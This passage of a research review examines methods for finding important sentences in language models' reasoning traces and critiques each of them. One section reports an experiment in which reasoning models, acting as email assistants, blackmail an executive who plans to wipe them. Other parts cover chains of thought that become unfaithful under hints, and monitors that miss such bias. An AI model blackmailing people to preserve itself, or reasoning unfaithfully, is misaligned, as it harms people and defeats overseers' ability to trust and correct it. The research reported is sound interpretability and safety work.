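A sentence's position also affects its attention score. The attention weights from each token add up to 1, so as a trace grows, the same total is spread across more sentences, which favours early ones. In the paper's illustration, two broadcasting sentences might each receive half the attention early in a trace, whereas ten might each receive a tenth by sentence 100. Tokens also attend more to nearby text, which favours late sentences because they are closer on average to the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason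 to expect the two effects to cancel out. They say they found no sign in exploratory analyses that position invalidates their findings, so they made no correction beyond leaving out the nearest sentences. A correction would still have been worthwhile, since the categories tend to occur at different points in a trace and position may affect the resampling scores too.

Suppression has a different weakness. The model can normally attend to all the earlier text, so blocking a sentence gives it an unfamiliar kind of input. For example, after sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, the model writes "Let's try that approach", which refers to nothing if sentence 13 is blocked. Some of the measured effect may be a reaction to the gap itself. The team acknowledges this and checks the results against resampling, which doesn't have the problem. The correlation of .20 between the two methods is some evidence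 for suppression's overall results, but very little for any single link.

The main advantage of receiver heads is that once the model has processed a trace, their attention weights are available without any further runs. Bogdan and colleagues suggest using them for that reason. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) goes further and treats the sentences with the highest receiver-head scores as the thought anchors. It reports that many of them are planning or self-reflective sentences, which matches the original finding about attention. But attention agrees only weakly with the other two measures, so these scores are better suited to choosing which sentences to resample than to replacing resampling.

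## Later tests, refinements and uses

When a researcher removes an idea by resampling a sentence, the model often restates the idea soon after, so replacing one sentence can understate how much it matters. Macar and colleagues addressed this problem in *Thought Branches*, released in October 2025. They also moved from mathematics to decisions, such as whether to blackmail someone, and asked why the model acted as it did.

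### Removing an idea for good

Resilience measures how hard it is to remove an idea from a trace. To calculate it for a sentence S, the researchers:

1. resample the trace from S onwards;
2. find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to S;
3. if it is similar enough, resample again from that sentence and return to step 2;
4. stop when the new text contains nothing similar enough.

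The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. The same procedure supplies rollouts from which the idea is completely absent, and Macar and colleagues use these for a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | nothing from S onwards resembles S) || p(A) ]

The original score only requires the first replacement sentence to differ from S. The stricter score has the drawback of selecting rollouts by what happens later in them. Suppose S is a plan to threaten to expose an executive's affair. A rollout in which nothing similar ever appears can hardly end in blackmail, so S will get a high score partly by definition.

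### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues adapted a scenario from earlier research on agentic misalignment, in which a model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. The team collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four publicly available reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model judged whether each response was blackmail.

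Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, the lowest resilience of any category in all four models. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of planning sentences. If half of all rollouts ended in blackmail, those values would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate.

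The contrast between categories depends on the stricter score, since they all looked about equally important under the original one. Selecting rollouts by later events may have raised the plans' scores. The result for self-preservation is more reliable, because such selection is more likely to inflate a score than to hide an effect. The team also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, which barely changed the blackmail rate.

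Macar and colleagues call the statements post-hoc rationalisations when presenting these results. In their discussion, they more carefully describe a null finding and note that a black-box method can miss a difference between what a model writes and what it represents internally. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the prompt instructs the model to consider what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. If that instruction and the emails about the wipe already made the model act to preserve itself, deleting a sentence that states the motive would change nothing.

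The team replies that in complex scenarios a model has to write down its goals and conclusions to reason with them. This is more convincing for a plan with several steps than for a motive, which the model might not need to work out in writing. The experiment shows that these models can blackmail someone without stating a wish to survive, but it doesn't show whether they have such a wish.

### Replacing sentences by hand

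Earlier researchers often tested a chain of thought by inserting sentences they had written themselves. Such edits are off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written them at that point. Macar and colleagues compared them with on-policy insertions, which they made by sampling many possible next sentences from the model and keeping those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or ethical concern.

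In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences had little effect on the final decision, whether they were handwritten, taken from other models, or written by the same model in other contexts. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour entirely. Even sentences composed by an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to them worked less well than on-policy ones.

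The team also classified what happened immediately after each insertion:

| Immediate effect | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten: none | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| On-policy: none | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten: change of plan | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| On-policy: change of plan | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the first two scenarios, the model was about twice as likely to ignore a handwritten sentence, but in mathematics the pattern reversed. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context, so a handwritten one can still fit the model's reasoning. Handwritten edits are therefore not always misleading, and the case for on-policy text is strongest in tasks that require judgement.

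Part of the advantage may come from how specific the sentences are. One on-policy insertion, "However, that's speculative", follows a far-fetched idea about stealing a passcode. A typical handwritten one is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to anything. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using the model's own words from that of making a more specific objection.

### Hints and "nudged reasoning"

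To study how a chain of thought becomes unfaithful, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

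They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that trace, and had it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In their view, the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less frequent when the model had seen a hint. They contrast this with a model settling on the hinted answer first and then inventing an argument for it. They note that in earlier research more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer, which would be odd if models simply adopted the hinted answers.

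The rise is unsurprising, because every selected trace ended in the hinted answer and so probably contained more and more argument for it. Its gradual shape is more informative, as is the fact that a model without the hint didn't immediately reject the reasoning. Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the pattern is due to hints.

If the interpretation is right, looking for thought anchors is a poor way to detect this kind of bias, because no single sentence is responsible. A monitor that searches for one false statement would have the same problem.

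The team used a form of resampling that takes less compute to study bias in hiring. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and varied only the name on each résumé. They generated 500 traces per version and ran one rollout from each sentence, rather than resampling a few traces intensively, then averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences.

When the model wrote that the question was only whether to interview the candidate, it became more likely to say yes, by as much as 7.5 percentage points. On one résumé, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 points. Sentences that favoured an interview also tended to be more common for Black female candidates than for white male ones (r = .25), the same direction as a bias found in earlier research. This can happen without the model mentioning ethnicity or gender.

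These averages can be hard to interpret. The team says that describing a candidate as overqualified tended to lead to a no, yet the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the rate of yes answers on four of the eight résumés. The model may already have counted the candidate's seniority against him before writing that sentence.

### Court cases

The finding that planning and uncertainty sentences matter most comes from ten mathematics problems, so it may not hold elsewhere. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tested it on legal reasoning in 2026 in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day project at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They used Claude to write 92 criminal cases and had reasoning models decide whether each defendant was guilty. They resampled a distilled Llama 70B model's reasoning on the 18 cases where verdicts varied most.

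Some sentences had an outsized effect on the verdict, but most of these recalled facts instead of making plans or expressing doubt. The students suggest this is because legal reasoning depends more on weighing many facts. A simpler explanation may be that fact retrieval was very common in these traces, so it could supply most of the anchors even if a typical fact-retrieval sentence mattered no more than any other. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing average scores between categories.

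The correlation between attention and importance was weak (r = .23). The original paper reported a similar figure for receiver heads, but the students averaged attention generally, which mostly picked out recent sentences. They also looked for receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found them concentrated in later layers. They describe this result as consistent with the original paper, although Bogdan and colleagues saw no such trend in that model.

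JeaniceK and fellow students found little overlap between the sentences that different methods ranked highly, and contrasted this with "high correlations" in Thought Anchors. But the correlations in the paper were low, at about 0.2, so weak agreement would not contradict it. The students also judged the overlap by eye and used different models for different methods, so their result can't show how much the methods themselves disagree.

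### Attribution with fewer model runs

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less compute-intensive way to link the steps of a trace. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the question, the chain of thought and the answer into units, which may be sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model over the remaining text, and records the average log probability per token of each later unit. A linear model converts these measurements into a score for every pair of units.

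In the default version, the score of an earlier unit s for a later unit t is simply:

score(s, t) = L(t with s present) − L(t with s removed)

Here L is the average log probability. The linear model has one unknown for each earlier unit, plus a baseline, and each removal supplies one equation. The model therefore returns exactly these differences, unless the researchers add an optional penalty that shrinks small scores. In a second version, which also removes units in pairs, the model does more than return these differences.

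Wei and colleagues object that resampling takes much more computation than their method, and that it describes a distribution of possible traces when a user may want an explanation of one. The first objection doesn't apply to attention suppression, which also needs about one forward pass per unit. They object instead to its use of KL divergence. Blocking a sentence might change the relative probabilities of words the model didn't write without changing the probability of the word it did write. KL divergence would register that as an effect, while the written word's log probability would not.

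Each method was scored by removing the units it ranked highest and measuring how much less probable the later text became. On a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of attention suppression, depending on the model. On logic puzzles the difference was under 4%, and suppression scored slightly higher for one model. On the mathematics problems, suppression did better without its logarithm for all four models, which supports the concern that the logarithm hides effects on single tokens.

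This test favours AttriCoT because both measure the fall in log probability when text is missing. The test is good evidence that AttriCoT predicts the effects of deletion, but not that its links are closer to the model's reasoning. Like suppression, AttriCoT keeps the rest of the trace fixed, so it can't show whether the model would have reached another answer without a given step.

### Predicting importance from text or activations

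*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports the argument in *Thought Anchors* that readers often can't recognise important sentences without resampling. The study resampled from each step of a trace to estimate the chance that the model would still reach its original answer. Few steps changed that chance much, and a language model acting as a judge failed to pick out precisely the steps that did. Models trained to find them did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones.

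The model's activations may be a better guide to which steps matter than its text. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes predicting resampling importance with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, because hundreds of rollouts per prompt take too much compute for large-scale use. It reports that probes identify important steps reliably and reduce the compute needed to run the model by many orders of magnitude. Researchers would still need resampling to produce the scores that the probe learns from, so they would save compute when they apply the probe to new traces.

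The same study presents the probes' success as a sign that importance scores reflect something real in the model's computation, but a probe could do well partly by detecting that a sentence is a plan. Importance varies by sentence category, and Bogdan and colleagues had already trained a classifier to recognise these categories from activations.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) develop a related idea in more detail in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They define a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. To find such steps, they deleted sentences one by one from correct mathematical traces. They kept each deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained fairly natural for the model. They tested five reasoning models.

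The order in which steps are deleted affects how many remain, and a good ranking should leave few. The researchers compared a ranking based on the model's internal signals with one by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, and with a random order. The internal ranking left 18% to 31% of the steps, and Gemini's left 31% to 43%. Gemini's ranking did worse than the random order for every model and dataset. The internal ranking beat the random order in nine of ten comparisons, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Much of the reduction therefore occurs because many steps are dispensable.

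The researchers then trained probes to distinguish important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 60% for Gemini. A step's activations depend only on that step and the text before it, so the signal is present before the model writes anything that uses the step. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the researchers gave the probes a step without the preceding text.

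The probes had a somewhat easier task than these figures suggest, because steps that the deletion procedure first kept and later discarded had no label, which left out many borderline cases. The labels also came from the internal ranking, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels to check that it wasn't circular.

A step may determine the direction of the reasoning even if the model doesn't need it afterwards. In the base-16 trace, sentence 13 proposes converting to decimal. Once the conversion is written out, a researcher could probably delete that sentence and still get 19, but resampling ranks it highest. These probes therefore can't replace measurements of counterfactual importance, even if they predict their own labels perfectly.

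Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use a measure closer to the forced-answer test. They track the probability of each answer at the end of every step, and find that models often move from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step, after which the answer's probability doesn't change. Probes could detect this step, and stopping there shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. However, this method identifies when the model has an answer, which may be long after the plan that led to it.

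### Uses and reception

*Hiding in Plain Sight* uses thought anchors to make reasoning traces less useful to competitors. A company can train a cheaper "student" model on traces from a stronger "teacher", a process called distillation. The paper's defence finds anchors with receiver heads and deletes them from the trace before anyone sees it. The teacher has already finished by then, so its answers stay the same. In the reported experiments, students trained on the edited traces learned less.

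The defence's success is only weak evidence that receiver heads find the right sentences, because the method deletes planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences first and uses attention scores second. The categories may account for much of the effect. The study also checked whether a student model comes to attend to the same sentences as its teacher. On mathematics, the rank correlation between their scores rose from .70 to .78 after distillation. Most of the agreement therefore existed before the student saw any of the teacher's traces, perhaps because both models respond to the same features of the text.

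*NEMI 2025 Notes* (2025) applied a statistical method for detecting sudden changes to find the first error in a published trace, choosing where to sample next based on the results so far. Macar and colleagues expect that this kind of selective sampling could let resampling use much less computation. For now, they consider resampling better suited to analysing traces afterwards than to monitoring a model as it runs.

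Wei and colleagues cite the original paper as a contribution to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The paper's latest version still has the heading from its submission to ICLR 2026, another major conference. Macar and colleagues presented *Thought Branches* as a poster at ICLR 2026.

In *I'm very excited about our vision for "mech interp" of CoT*, Nanda advised studying attention, intervening on the text and, above all, resampling, rather than just reading the chain of thought. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, argue that a chain of thought "can tell us a lot" even though it isn't always faithful. They also say that black-box and white-box methods converge on the same sentences, but this overstates the agreement because the correlations are weak. They warn that the opportunity to interpret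 models this way may end soon, presumably because future models may do less of their reasoning in readable text.

Nikankin and colleagues argue that activations give a more faithful view of reasoning than text does. They suggest that methods that encode steps in isolation, a group in which they include Thought Anchors, may miss important signals. This criticism applies to the filter that compares sentences by meaning, but not to the resampling, in which the model continues from the whole preceding trace. The broader argument for using activations is stronger, because in their experiments a capable model that read the full text still did much worse than a small probe with access to the activations.
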